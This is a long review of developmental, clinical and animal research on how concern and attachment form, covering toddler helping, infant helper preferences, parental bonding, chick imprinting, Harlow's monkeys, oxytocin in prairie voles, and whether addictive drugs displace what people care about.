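Toddlers also help people who are merely stuck. In 2006 Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello had an adult fail at ten simple tasks in front of 18-month-olds, for instance by dropping a marker and reaching for it without success. In the control version, the adult threw the marker down on purpose. According to *Means-Inference as a Source of Variability in Early Helping*, the children did the helpful thing significantly more often than in the control on six of the ten tasks.

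Warneken, Hare and colleagues (2007), in *Spontaneous Altruism by Chimpanzees and Young Children*, tested whether children of this age help in order to get something. One adult snatched another's pen and put it where only the child could reach it. The pen's owner reached for it in front of some children, and offered some children a toy in exchange. Of the 18 children who saw her reach, 16 gave her the pen at least once in ten trials. Offering a toy made no difference to whether children helped. Most of the helping came in the first 30 seconds, before she had called the child's name. In a similar test, 12 of 18 chimpanzees helped a human they hardly knew, so the tendency may be older than our species.

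Rewards can even reduce helping. *Why help others?* describes an experiment in which 20-month-olds helped less after receiving a material reward, but not after receiving praise. Older children may respond differently to a promised reward. *Preschoolers' Helping Motivations* cites a study in which more 4- and 5-year-olds helped after hearing that they would get something for it.

Still, a toddler who hands over a pen may just enjoy joining in. *Is young children's helping affected by helpees' need?* found that preschoolers, but not infants, selectively helped people in need. Robert Hepach, Amrisha Vaish and Tomasello found stronger evidence of concern in 2012 by measuring two-year-olds' pupils, which widen with arousal. The children's pupils shrank after an adult got help, whether from the child or someone else, and stayed wider if nobody helped. A child who only wanted to join in should have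 been less satisfied when someone else helped. Critics think a wish to interact, or to do as adults ask, better explains such findings.

Other experimenters asked toddlers to give up something of their own, such as a favourite hair clip, or a blanket for an adult who was cold. Some children of 18 and 30 months did, but they found this harder than other kinds of helping.

### Whether infants prefer helpers

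In 2007 Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom reported that babies prefer a character who helps a stranger to one who hinders it. The babies watched a wooden shape with eyes struggle to climb a hill while one character pushed it up and another pushed it down. When the experimenters held out both characters, all 12 six-month-olds and 14 of the 16 ten-month-olds reached for the helper.

Other laboratories have often failed to repeat such results. Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues (2015), in *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers*, failed twice to reproduce a related puppet experiment in which 75% of 9-month-olds had chosen the helper. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, had detailed advice from Hamlin, but only 16 of their 32 infants chose the helper. ManyBabies, a consortium of infant researchers, ran the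 largest test, repeating the hill experiment in 37 laboratories with Hamlin among the organisers. The final sample included 567 infants, and 49% of those who saw the social version chose the helper, about what chance would produce.

In *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) say this result is hard to interpret. Infants may have no such preference, the procedure may have failed to reveal it, or the pandemic may have affected the babies. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* did find a preference, using a different scene and measuring where infants looked instead of what they reached for. But infants also look longer at things that surprise or confuse them, so this measure is ambiguous too. If the preference exists, it is probably weaker or more dependent on the procedure than the 2007 figures suggested. It would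 also be only indirect evidence of concern, since a baby might like a helpful character without caring what happens to the one on the hill.

### How soon parents feel love

A newborn can give almost nothing in return for its parents' love. The psychologist Gopnik argues in *A Very Human Answer to One of AI's Deepest Dilemmas* that theories of morality based on bargaining therefore describe this love poorly. A carer extends her own interests to include the child's, rather than trading one against the other.

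Parents' love for their baby often doesn't begin at the moment of birth, though many expect it to. In the 1970s the British paediatrician Aidan Macfarlane asked 97 mothers in Oxford when they had first felt love for their baby, and 41% said during pregnancy, 24% at birth, 27% in the first week and 8% later. In 1980 Kay Robson and Channi Kumar reported that about 40% of first-time mothers in their London research, and about 25% of mothers who already had children, remembered feeling mainly indifferent when they first held the baby. Indifference was more common after a painful labour, and most of these mothers felt affection within a week. All these answers rely on memory, and some mothers may have been reluctant to admit that love came late.

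Researchers have studied fathers much less. In a 1974 study of only 30 first-time fathers in London, Martin Greenberg and Norman Morris described the men as absorbed in their babies within days of the birth. In later interviews, many fathers described a love that grew over several months as the baby began to smile and respond, so a strong bond can evidently start slowly.

Surveys of mothers have found impaired bonding in from a few per cent to well over a tenth, depending on the questionnaire, the cut-off and the baby's age, so there is no firm figure for how many parents have lasting difficulty bonding. Many of these mothers feel irritated or trapped but still love the child. Persistent rejection, in which a mother wishes the baby would disappear, is much rarer. Mothers with postnatal depression are more likely to experience it, and it often improves with treatment.

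Adoptive parents show that neither pregnancy nor shared genes is necessary for parental love. Laura Hamilton, Simon Cheng and Brian Powell found in 2007 that American adoptive couples gave their children at least as much time and money as couples raising biological children did. Julie Selwyn and colleagues estimated in 2014 that about 3% of adoptions in England broke down over 12 years. Neither study measured love directly. An adoption can break down because a badly hurt child becomes violent, even if his parents love him, and some adoptions last without much warmth.

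Adoptive parents are also unusual, because they want a child badly enough to spend years getting one, and agencies turn some applicants away. Step-parents, by contrast, often acquire a child because they love the child's parent. The psychologists Martin Daly and Margo Wilson found that step-parents were much more likely than genetic parents to kill a young child, although such killings are very rare in both groups. People can therefore come to love a child who is not genetically theirs, but living with the child does not guarantee it.

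### Whether a mother's commitment depends on her circumstances

In *Mother Nature* (1999), the American anthropologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy argued that evolution made a mother's love depend on circumstances, rather than giving women an instinct to love every baby they bear. A human child needs many years of food and care, more than a mother could usually provide alone, which makes the trade-off in Hamilton's rule between one child and the others greater. Hrdy therefore expects a mother's commitment to depend on her age, her health, the baby's prospects and, above all, how much help she has, and to be most fragile in the first days, before nursing and close contact have strengthened the bond.

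Her historical evidence is that European parents abandoned babies on a scale hard to reconcile with an automatic instinct. Between 1756 and 1760, when the London Foundling Hospital had to accept every infant brought to it, it took in nearly 15,000, of whom fewer than 5,000 lived long enough to become apprentices. Foundling homes in France and Italy also took in huge numbers, and many of the children died.

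Critics reply that a mother can give up a baby she loves. Many of the women who gave up babies were destitute or unmarried, and in parts of Italy the authorities pressed unmarried mothers to hand theirs over. In London, mothers often left a scrap of cloth or a coin so they could identify the child later, and a few came back. The historian Linda Pollock examined hundreds of diaries and autobiographies from the sixteenth century onwards and found parents who were attached to their children and grieved for them. But her writers were mostly literate and better off than these women, so their diaries show what parents felt when they could afford to keep a child.

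Hrdy's claim could be true even if these mothers felt something for their babies. She also describes how nineteenth-century French reformers tried to reduce abandonment in Paris by having poor women stay with their newborns and nurse them for about eight days. The proportion who then abandoned their babies fell by more than half, although the women were as poor as before. This fits the idea that commitment grows through contact, but it was not a randomised trial, and women determined to give up a baby may have gone elsewhere.

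In *Death Without Weeping* (1992), the American anthropologist Nancy Scheper-Hughes described a shantytown in north-eastern Brazil where so many infants died of hunger and disease that mothers held back their love until a baby seemed likely to live. They sometimes judged a weak baby to have no will to live, gave it less care, and showed little grief when it died. In the 1960s Scheper-Hughes fed and nursed one such boy against his mother's advice. When she returned years later, he was a young man and his mother's favourite.

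Marilyn Nations and Linda-Anne Rebhun, who worked in another part of north-eastern Brazil, disputed Scheper-Hughes's earlier articles in 1988. The mothers they knew went to great lengths to find treatment for sick babies, but their efforts often failed because of poverty and bad clinics. Mothers who didn't cry at a funeral believed that tears would wet the dead child's wings and keep it from reaching heaven, so the lack of tears is poor evidence of indifference. But this objection doesn't explain the reduced care that Scheper-Hughes reported, and the two shantytowns may have differed.

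In 2013 Scheper-Hughes reported that far fewer infants were dying in the shantytown. Women now had fewer children, expected each one to survive and grieved openly when one did not. Many other things had changed in Brazil, but this evidence supports Hrdy's view over the idea that some mothers lack the capacity for love. People in the same community held back from babies under some conditions and loved them under others, and in the boy's case the same woman did both.

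### When concern largely fails to form

Psychopathy is a personality disorder marked by little guilt or empathy and by manipulative, impulsive and often criminal behaviour. In a household survey of Great Britain published in 2009, Jeremy Coid and colleagues estimated its prevalence at 0.6%. A 2021 meta-analysis by Ana Sanz-García and colleagues found an average of 4.5% in general adult samples, but only 1.2% in studies that used the standard clinical checklist. These figures only approximate the proportion of people who lack concern for others, because a cold but law-abiding person can score below the cut-off, and reckless and criminal behaviour raises the score of someone who still loves his children.

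Lack of concern may also be partly habit. In 2013 Harma Meffert and colleagues scanned the brains of 18 violent offenders with psychopathy while they watched films of hands being caressed or hurt. Their brains responded less than those of other men, but the difference shrank when the researchers asked the offenders to try to feel what the people in the films felt. Some of them may be able to share another person's feelings but seldom do so unasked, though even a brain response as strong as other men's would not prove that they cared.

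Psychologists measure callous-unemotional traits, such as a lack of guilt, in children. Some of the Romanian adoptees had these traits. Richard Rowe and colleagues reported in 2010 that nearly half of British children aged 5 to 16 with conduct disorder had high levels of these traits, compared with a few per cent of those without the disorder. Conduct disorder is a persistent pattern of aggression, theft or other serious rule-breaking.

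Genes have a large influence on how callous children are. In 2005, Essi Viding and colleagues studied teachers' ratings of 7-year-old twins in England and Wales. About two-thirds of the difference in callousness between the highest-scoring children and the average was associated with genes. Because parents and children share genes, a cold parent may have a callous child even if the parent's coldness didn't cause the callousness. A callous child may also receive less affection because he is hard to love.

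Three kinds of study help to separate these possibilities:

- **Adoption.** In 2016 Luke Hyde and colleagues reported on 561 American families who had adopted a baby. Children whose birth mothers had more severe histories of antisocial behaviour were more callous at 27 months, even though these mothers had not raised them. The link disappeared when the adoptive mother gave a lot of praise and encouragement.
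- **Identical twins.** Rebecca Waller and colleagues found in 2018 that the twin who received harsher or less warm parenting tended to have more callous-unemotional traits. Genes can't explain a difference between identical twins, although one twin's behaviour could still have provoked the harshness.
- **Random assignment.** In the Bucharest trial, boys assigned to foster care had fewer of these traits at about 12 than boys assigned to usual care. There was no such difference among girls.

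Warm care can therefore reduce callousness, perhaps substantially in some children, but it does not reliably remove it. When David Hawes and Mark Dadds trained the parents of boys with conduct problems, the boys with high callous-unemotional traits improved less than the others. They responded to rewards about as well as the other boys did, but less to discipline such as time-outs.

### Caring about someone and caring about everyone

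Even most people without these traits care strongly about only a few others. When researchers ask people to list everyone whose death would devastate them, they usually name about a dozen. The British anthropologist Robin Dunbar estimates that a person's innermost circle, the people they would turn to in a crisis, has about five members.

Concern for one person can work against concern for others. In 1995 Batson and colleagues told students about Sheri Summers, a fictitious 10-year-old with a terminal illness who was waiting for help from a charity. The students could move her to the front of the queue, ahead of children who needed the help more or had waited longer. Nearly three-quarters of those asked to imagine her feelings moved her, compared with about a third of those asked to stay objective. *Social drives 1* treats such choices as an ordinary result of sympathy, which can lead someone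 to help one person at the expense of another, or to relieve suffering now in a way that makes it worse later. According to the paper, the simplest reason sympathy so often fails to start is that nobody is thinking about the sufferer.

People say they value the welfare of others beyond their own circle. In Schwartz's surveys, respondents in most countries rank benevolence, which covers the welfare of people they are in frequent contact with, as their most important value. Universalism, which covers the welfare of all people and of nature, usually comes close behind. But ranking a value highly requires no sacrifice, and few people who rank universalism highly spend nearly as much on distant strangers as on their own families. Gopnik notes that many religious traditions see it as moral progress when people extend the care they give their families to everyone, so these traditions evidently do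 not expect this to happen by itself.

Children who get steady care and parents who get enough support appear to come to care about someone very reliably. Strong concern for people in general is much less common, and no study has found an upbringing that dependably produces it. How reliably people come to care about someone is therefore a poor guide to how reliably they come to care about everyone.

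## Animal experiments on how bonds form

The Bucharest researchers could change where children lived. Animal researchers have also chosen what a newborn becomes attached to, controlled its upbringing from the first hour, and removed part of its brain to see whether the attachment still formed.

### How a chick learns whom to follow

Chickens, ducks and geese can walk within hours of hatching, and they soon start to follow a large moving thing nearby, usually their mother. They learn what she looks like and come to prefer her to other hens. Biologists call this filial imprinting. The Austrian zoologist Konrad Lorenz made it famous in the 1930s, when he got goslings to follow him instead of a goose.

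Gabriel Horn, Mark Johnson and Brian McCabe, working in Cambridge, found that two separate processes produce this behaviour. The first is a crude inborn preference. Chicks that have never seen another animal tend to approach a stuffed jungle fowl, the wild relative of the domestic chicken, attracted mainly by its head and neck. *Filial Imprinting* (McCabe, 2026) reports that they will also approach a stuffed duck, or even a stuffed polecat, which is a predator. The preference does not appear in chicks left undisturbed in a dark incubator, but a little handling is enough to bring it out.

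This preference can lead a chick to a hen, but not specifically to its mother. To recognize its mother, the chick needs a second process that stores the appearance of whatever it has been looking at. After four 50-minute sessions with one stuffed fowl, chicks can tell it from another with similar plumage. Early in this learning, they briefly prefer things that look slightly different from what they have just seen, which probably helps them learn how one hen looks from several angles.

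The evidence that the two processes are separate comes from a small region of the chick's forebrain called the intermediate and medial mesopallium (IMM). Chicks that lose this region on both sides before training don't imprint, though researchers have found no other change in their behaviour. In 1984, Horn and McCabe found that the lesions severely weakened the preference of chicks trained on a red box but had much less effect on those trained on a stuffed fowl. According to *Visual Imprinting in Birds*, researchers discovered the inborn preference because it survived these lesions. A nerve poison called DSP4 also impairs imprinting but leaves the inborn preference intact.

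A chick without its IMM will therefore still go to a hen, but it won't learn to recognise its own mother. Chicks have something like the crude innate detector that Turner's critics proposed. They inherit a rough template for a hen and learn to recognise a particular one through experience.

### When the first thing a chick sees is a box

Most imprinting experiments use artificial objects, such as a rotating red box or blue cylinder with a light inside. Researchers show a chick one of the objects and later let it choose between the two. Its preference score is the percentage of its approach movements towards the familiar object. If a chick takes 85 steps towards the box it knows and 15 towards the cylinder, it scores 85. A score of 50 means no preference.

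Fifteen minutes with the box can produce a preference that lasts at least two days. An hour produces much the same score, but McCabe reports that chicks with the longer training kept more of their original preference when researchers showed them the other object the next day. Preferences with similar scores can therefore differ in robustness, and the difference shows only when something disturbs them.

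Sleep also matters. In one experiment, chicks that could rest from 5 to 11 hours after training began had an average score of 85. Others spent those hours in a wheel that turned for one minute at a random time in every half hour. They averaged 56, even though they could rest afterwards. During the first day, the chick's brain seems to form a second store for the memory. *Mapping the Neural Substrates of Recent and Remote Visual Imprinting Memory* reports that removing the IMM less than three hours after training disrupts the memory, but by 26 hours a chick can recognise the object without it. Researchers have not yet located the second store.

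Chicks imprint most readily in their first few days. Thyroid hormone helps to control this sensitive period, and extra hormone can't extend it beyond about ten days after hatching. Learning also helps to end the period, since a chick with nothing suitable to look at stays ready to imprint for longer.

A chick's attachment to a box may not be permanent. In 1985 Johnson, Johan Bolhuis and Horn trained chicks on either a red box or a stuffed fowl and tested them again a day later. Both groups had shifted towards the fowl, because the inborn preference had grown stronger. Living with other chicks also weakens a preference for a box. These influences would tend to correct an early mistake in a farmyard, but a chick in a laboratory may have no hen to turn to.

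With enough exposure, a chick very reliably becomes attached to something, but what that is depends on its surroundings. Nearly all chicks follow hens only because hens are nearly always around them.

The work on chicks led Johnson and his colleagues to look for a similar preference in people. They found that newborn babies turn to follow face-like patterns more than scrambled ones, and proposed that this preference helps babies learn individual faces. But recognising a face is only a small part of becoming attached to someone, and a chick's approach to a box doesn't suggest that the chick cares what happens to the box. Human attachment also takes months to form, and the Bucharest children could form new bonds after the age of two, so nothing in humans closely matches the few days in which a chick learns what to follow.

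### Harlow's cloth and wire mothers

In the 1950s Harry Harlow, a psychologist at the University of Wisconsin, tested the idea, which Bowlby also rejected, that infants love their mothers because mothers feed them. He separated eight newborn rhesus monkeys from their mothers and gave each of them two artificial ones, one made of bare wire and the other covered in soft towelling. Four of the infants got their milk from the wire mother, and the other four got it from the cloth mother.

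Both groups drank about the same amount and gained weight equally well, but they spent most of their time on the cloth figure. After the first few weeks, they typically clung to it for 15 hours a day or more, and they rarely spent more than an hour or two on the wire one, even if it was their only source of milk. When Harlow frightened them with a toy bear that beat a drum, they ran to the cloth figure, clung to it, and after a while turned to look at the bear. In a strange room, they explored as long as the cloth figure was there, but many crouched, rocked or screamed without it.

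The infants also seem to have learned what their own figure looked like. One was born a month early, before Harlow's team had made a face for its cloth mother, so the head was a plain wooden ball. After 180 days the team gave the infant two new cloth mothers with painted faces. It turned both heads around to see only the smooth backs, and did so again each time the experimenters turned them to the front.

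So in monkeys, too, an innate liking for something simple, such as soft contact, can lead to attachment to a particular object. Infants become attached to a cloth figure that is merely soft and stays where it is, which may help explain why children become attached to caregivers who give them little.

But these attachments did not prepare the monkeys to care for others. Many of those raised with artificial mothers grew up unable to mate normally. Females who did have young often ignored or attacked their first infant, although several cared adequately for later ones.

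### Isolation and recovery

Harlow's group went on to raise monkeys with no company at all. In 1965 he, Robert Dodsworth and Margaret Harlow described what happened after 3, 6 and 12 months of total isolation:

- Monkeys isolated for 3 months were badly shocked when they came out, and one refused to eat and died. The others were soon playing almost normally.
- After 6 months, the isolated monkeys huddled, rocked and hardly played with others.
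- After 12 months, they showed almost no social behaviour, and the researchers stopped the play sessions because normal monkeys were attacking them.

Several attempts to help monkeys isolated for six months failed, and the damage looked permanent. Companions of the same age frightened them and often attacked them. Harlow and Stephen Suomi then introduced four males, just out of six months' isolation, to normal females three months old, an age when monkeys still cling more than they fight. The females followed the males into their corners and held on to them, and within weeks the males were clinging back and starting to play. By the age of about a year, the males behaved much like normal monkeys. Melinda Novak and Harlow later had considerable success with monkeys isolated for a whole year.

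The groups were small, and recovery in a laboratory playroom doesn't prove that the males would have managed in a wild troop. But the results undermine the belief that a sensitive period for social behaviour had closed at six months. The isolated monkeys could still form bonds if they had a persistent, unthreatening companion. The foster parents in Bucharest may have helped withdrawn children in a similar way.

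Many people have condemned these experiments for causing severe and often lasting suffering. Critics also argue that studies of children in institutions had already shown much of the harm isolation does. John Gluck, who studied under Harlow, later became a prominent critic of such research.

Rhesus monkeys are much closer to humans than chicks are, but they cling to their mothers from birth and grow up several times faster, so six months of a monkey's life has no precise human equivalent. Total isolation is also harsher than life in even a very bad orphanage, where children at least see staff and one another. The monkeys therefore show more about what can go wrong, and whether it can be reversed, than about how much care a child needs.

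### Pair bonds in prairie voles

Bonds between adults are harder to study in animals, because laboratory mice and rats don't form lasting pairs. Prairie voles, small rodents of the North American grasslands, often do. *But What Behavior?* reports that field researchers kept catching the same two prairie voles together, while they usually caught nearby montane voles alone.

To study bonding, researchers tether a vole's partner in one chamber and a stranger of the partner's sex in another, and let the vole move freely between them. A bonded vole spends far more time huddled against its partner than against the stranger, which it often attacks.

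By the 1990s there was good evidence that these bonds depend on the hormone oxytocin. When experimenters infused oxytocin into the brains of females whose ovaries they had removed, the females came to prefer a particular male. According to *The prairie vole gut–brain–microbiota-axis*, adding a drug that blocks oxytocin prevented this. Prairie voles also have far more oxytocin receptors in the nucleus accumbens, a brain region involved in reward, than vole species that don't form pairs. In *Limbic oxytocin receptor expression alters molecular signaling and social avoidance behavior*, reducing the number of these receptors by up to 40% in parts of the brain was enough to make females avoid other voles.

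It was therefore surprising when Berendzen, Sharma and colleagues (2023) found, in *Oxytocin receptor is not required for social attachment in prairie voles*, that voles with no working oxytocin receptor still bonded. The team used gene editing to create three separate lines of these voles. After a week with a mate, males and females from all three lines preferred spending time with that mate over a stranger, about as strongly as normal voles did. In most groups, they also attacked strangers more than their partners.

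The voles lacking the receptor looked after their pups normally too, and mothers could nurse at least some of them to weaning. But fewer of their pups survived, and those that did weighed less, probably because the mothers released less milk. Mice without the receptor can't release milk at all, and their pups die within a day. Since losing the same receptor affects two rodents so differently, a result from voles may not apply to humans.

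### Slower and less selective bonds

Later experiments found effects that a test after a week of living together had missed. In *Oxytocin receptor controls promiscuity and development in prairie voles*, voles without the oxytocin receptor showed a weaker preference for their partner than other voles after a short time together, but caught up after a longer time.

*Loss of oxytocin receptor function disrupts neural signatures of pair bonding* (Long, Hoglen and colleagues, 2026) found that losing the receptor affects females and males differently. Females without the receptor were less friendly to a male at first meeting, but after only six hours they preferred him to a stranger, as normal females did. After five days with a female, all ten normal males strongly preferred her. Of the nine males without the receptor, five strongly preferred their partner, but three strongly preferred the stranger.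 With so few animals, the true share of males without the receptor that strongly prefer the stranger could be anywhere from less than 10% to about 70%.

Friendships seem to depend on the receptor more than pair bonds do. Prairie voles also form lasting preferences for companions of the same sex, which a team led by Annaliese Beery at Berkeley studied in 2025. Normal voles preferred a new cage-mate to a stranger within a day. Voles without the receptor did not, though most had formed the preference after a week. Their friendships were also less stable, according to The Transmitter's *Oxytocin prompts prairie voles to oust outsiders fortifying their friendships*. When females had to press a lever to reach another vole, normal females worked harder for a friend than for a stranger. Those without the receptor did not, according to Popular Science's *Love hormone could be key to friendship*, but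 they still worked harder for a mate.

### Redundancy, and the difference between deleting and blocking

One explanation for these results is redundancy, meaning that more than one process can produce a bond. Oxytocin can also act on a receptor for vasopressin, a closely related hormone, and blocking that receptor in male voles before they mate can also prevent a bond. If either route is usually enough, losing one will slow bonding or make it fail more often without abolishing it. Long and colleagues saw roughly this pattern in males, and they call pair bonding "a robust behavior that is not solely driven by oxytocin signaling."

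Redundancy doesn't explain why blocking the receptor with a drug has a larger effect than never having it. Berendzen and colleagues consider two possible reasons. The drugs in the older experiments may have blocked other receptors too, which would mean the oxytocin receptor was never as important as it seemed. Or a brain that develops without the receptor may come to rely on something else, while a brain that suddenly loses the receptor's function may have no substitute ready. The team looked for such compensation and found no increase in the voles' oxytocin or vasopressin, but they could not rule out subtler changes.

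Using gene editing to remove the oxytocin receptor from adult voles would help distinguish these explanations. If voles that grew up with the receptor then failed to bond, those that never had it must have compensated during development. If the edited voles bonded normally, the older drugs were probably affecting something else. Removing the vasopressin receptor, alone and together with the oxytocin receptor, would test whether the two can substitute for each other.

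The deletion experiments are therefore better evidence about reliability than about robustness. They show that a bond can form in an animal that never had a receptor once thought essential. But the receptor was missing in every case before the voles met, so the results don't show whether an established bond would survive its sudden loss. To test that, researchers would have to let a normal pair bond before removing or blocking the receptor. That would also be closer to the case of a person who takes a drug after years of loving someone.

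The experiments also mainly measured huddling, sniffing and aggression, which are signs of attachment. The best evidence of anything like concern in voles comes from a 2016 study by James Burkett and colleagues. When a vole returned after mild shocks that its partner had not seen, the partner groomed it more than usual. Voles did not do this for strangers, and blocking oxytocin receptors in one part of the brain stopped it. Neither Berendzen's nor Long's team tested whether voles without the receptor still comfort their partners, so the backup that preserves their bonds may not extend to comforting.

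Voles recognise each other largely by smell, and pair bonding evolved separately in their ancestors and ours, so its chemistry may differ in people. Trials of oxytocin in people with psychiatric conditions have had mixed results. The vole experiments are a good reason to look for similar backups in the human brain, but they can't show that humans have them.

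## Whether addictive drugs displace what people care about

Some parents who love their children leave them alone for a night to buy and use heroin. Critics cite such cases against the idea that people care about anyone for their own sake. A child and heroin have little in common except that both act on the brain's reward system. If heroin can replace the child, critics argue, then the parent must have valued the child for the reward. Josie's love for Jason fits this pattern, since another rich man would do as well. Addicted people also give up friends and careers. Critics conclude that nearly everything people say they value is a means to reward, which drugs provide more directly.

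The cases show that the drug can compete with the child, but not that it can substitute for him, as the objection assumes. A man dying of thirst would trade his wedding ring for water, though the water gives him nothing that he got from the ring. To show that heroin is a substitute, a critic would need to find parents who stopped missing their children once they had enough of the drug. Many addicted parents do miss their children and are ashamed of having left them.

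### Wanting and liking

The objection also assumes that drugs displace what people care about because they are more pleasant. The psychologists Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge have argued since 1993 that addiction often doesn't work this way, because the brain has separate processes for being drawn to a thing, which they call "wanting", and for enjoying it, which they call "liking".

Rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, much as human babies do. In the 1980s most researchers thought that the brain chemical dopamine produced pleasure, so they expected that blocking it would reduce the lip-licking, but it didn't. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes rats that had lost 98–99% of the dopamine in the relevant brain areas. These rats never ate or drank voluntarily, but they still licked their lips when an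 experimenter put sugar solution in their mouths. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue food more eagerly without appearing to enjoy it more.

Their theory of addiction combines this finding with two others. In some people, repeated doses of a drug, with breaks in between, make the dopamine system overreact to the drug and to anything associated with it, such as a pipe or a street corner. This change can last for years after the person stops taking the drug. Since dopamine produces wanting, the person wants the drug more and more, whether or not they still enjoy it as much.

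Several findings in people fit the theory. In a ten-year study of drinkers, those who became addicted wanted alcohol more over time, while their liking for it stayed high and steady. In an experiment, cocaine users could press one button for a very small dose of cocaine or another for salt water. They said that both buttons were worthless and that they were pressing them equally often, but they kept pressing the cocaine button more.

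In an extreme case, researchers stimulated part of rats' brains whenever they encountered a rod that gave mild electric shocks. Normal rats avoid such a rod after touching it once or twice. The stimulated rats kept returning to it, and climbed over a barrier to reach it, although nothing suggested they had begun to enjoy the shocks.

A mother who leaves her son to buy heroin therefore isn't necessarily choosing the greater pleasure. Other researchers give more weight to habit or the distress of withdrawal, and Robinson and Berridge agree that many people take drugs partly to escape distress. But those explanations don't support the objection either. Someone who takes heroin to stop feeling ill isn't getting from it what she got from her son.

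Dopamine may have been driving the love as well, but that wouldn't mean dopamine was what the person loved. In shard theory's example, reward teaches a baby to want juice rather than the reward itself.

### Mother rats, pups and cocaine

A mother rat's interest in her pups is one of the strongest motives researchers can test against a drug in the laboratory. Mattson et al. (2001), in *Comparison of two positive reinforcing stimuli*, taught nursing mothers to associate one chamber with three pups and another with a cocaine injection, then tested which chamber they preferred. Mothers tested eight days after giving birth preferred the pup chamber, while those tested on day 10 or day 16 preferred the cocaine chamber.

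Seip and Morrell (2007), in *Increasing the incentive salience of cocaine challenges preference for pup- over cocaine-associated stimuli*, found that making cocaine more attractive could challenge the preference for pups even in the first days after birth.

The switch to the cocaine chamber after day 8 may have more to do with the pups' age than with cocaine. Rat pups need their mother less as they grow, and they are ready for weaning at about three weeks, so a mother may be less drawn to her pups on day 16 than she was a week earlier.

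Mothers that prefer a chamber associated with cocaine can still care for their litters. Pereira and Morrell (2020), in *Infralimbic Cortex Biases Preference Decision Making for Offspring over Competing Cocaine-Associated Stimuli*, used a dose of cocaine low enough that some mothers would prefer the cocaine-associated chamber and others the pup-associated one. Neither pups nor cocaine were present during the test. Afterwards the mothers went back to their home cages, and all of them were nursing within an hour, including those that had preferred the cocaine chamber. The next morning the researchers scattered three pups around each cage, and every mother brought all three back to the nest within a minute.

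However, drugs can disturb parental care itself. *Psychostimulants and social behaviors* describes experiments in which three days of methamphetamine, even at a low dose, reduced prairie voles' contact with pups, and repeated doses of methylphenidate, a stimulant prescribed for attention disorders, made nursing rats slower to retrieve their pups. The animals had no choice about taking the drugs, and a slow mother may have been overstimulated or distracted, so her behaviour doesn't show that she preferred the drug to her pups.

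### Company or drugs

In most older addiction experiments, a rat alone in a cage had nothing to do except press a lever that delivered a drug. In 2018 Marco Venniro, working in Yavin Shaham's laboratory at the US National Institute on Drug Abuse (NIDA), gave rats a choice between a lever that delivered methamphetamine or heroin and one that opened a door to a companion for a minute.

NIDA's *Rats Prefer Social Interaction to Heroin or Methamphetamine* (2019) reports that rats chose a companion over the drug more than 90% of the time, even after many days of taking methamphetamine and behaving in ways that resemble human addiction. According to *Volitional social interaction prevents drug addiction in rat models* (2018), the result did not depend on the drug, the dose, the rat's sex or how addicted it seemed. The rats chose company less often when the experimenters delayed it or shocked them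 for choosing it.

Choosing company also affected later craving. Rats that have to go without a drug usually seek it more as the weeks pass. Male rats that lost access to methamphetamine pressed the lever for it about 15 times in half an hour on the first day of abstinence and about 32 times on day 45. Males that had given up the drug for company went from about 20 presses to 25, and the researchers found no significant increase in craving.

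Alcohol produced the opposite result. In *Wistar rats choose alcohol over social interaction in a discrete-choice model* (Augier, Schwabl and colleagues, 2022), 28 of 32 rats preferred alcohol to company. Keeping rats alone for weeks made them work more than twice as hard for a companion, yet they still chose alcohol about 96% of the time. They often continued to choose it when it required 10 to 16 times as many lever presses.

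Neither result says much about what rats care about, as a comparison with sweetened water makes clear:

| Choice | Result |
|---|---|
| Methamphetamine or company | Company, more than 90% of the time |
| Alcohol or company | Alcohol preferred by 28 of 32 rats |
| Cocaine or sweetened water | Sweetened water preferred by 94% of rats |
| Alcohol or sweetened water | Alcohol preferred by only about 15% of rats |

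The cocaine figure comes from an experiment by Magalie Lenoir and colleagues, described in *Understanding Addiction Using Animal Models*, and the last figure comes from earlier work by Augier's group. Most rats, then, would give up cocaine or alcohol for water flavoured with saccharin, which contains no calories. These tests measure which of two rewards attracts a rat more strongly at that moment, not what matters most in its life. The same is true when one of the rewards is company.

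The results also depend on the testing method. Rats will work very hard for cocaine, but cocaine also makes them more active. *Cocaine Is Low on the Value Ladder of Rats* reports that when rats had to wait ten minutes after each dose, so that this effect could wear off, they worked no harder for cocaine than for sweetened water. *Differences in social interaction- vs. cocaine reward in mouse vs. rat* used chambers instead of levers, and its nine rats spent about as much time in the chamber associated with company as in the one associated with cocaine.

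Venniro's experiments are strong evidence that an animal can still prefer something else to a drug after taking a lot of it. Venniro warned that human social life is far more complicated. A rat gets a companion by pressing a lever, but a man who has stolen from his brother may find that his brother refuses to see him.

### Addiction and recovery in people

Most people who try an addictive drug don't become addicted. Robinson and Berridge estimate that 25–40% of people who try heroin become addicted, and that under 4% of people prescribed opioids for pain develop problematic use. US national surveys have generally found that dependence is most common among people who have smoked tobacco, less common among those who have used alcohol or cocaine, and least common among those who have used cannabis.

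Tobacco's position in that order is a reason not to treat dependence as a measure of lost values. Many smokers try and fail to quit for decades while raising children and keeping their friends. Cigarettes are legal, fairly cheap and compatible with a day's work, so smokers seldom have to choose between smoking and anything they love. Heroin users face that choice much more often, partly because of what the drug does to them and partly because it is expensive and illegal.

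The American sociologist Lee Robins studied soldiers who came home from Vietnam in 1971. Heroin had been cheap, pure and easy to get there, and many of the men had become addicted. Most of the addicted men did not become addicted again in the years after their return, although many used heroin again. This may be partly because drug cues lose much of their power in places where a person has never used the drug. Heroin was also harder to get back home, and the men had families and jobs. But many of them would probably never have tried it without the war, so their recovery may be a poor guide to the prospects of someone who became addicted in his home town and still lives there.

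In contingency management, clinics give patients vouchers or small prizes for urine tests that show no drug use. Randomised trials have repeatedly found that more patients stay off drugs while the rewards last, though the benefit tends to shrink afterwards. So a modest voucher can sometimes get a patient to stop using drugs when his love for his daughter had not. This is no reason to think he cares more about vouchers, since the voucher arrives the same day and depends on a single test, whereas one more dose tonight makes no visible difference to his daughter's childhood. Delay also mattered for Venniro's rats, which were more likely to take the drug when they had to wait for company.

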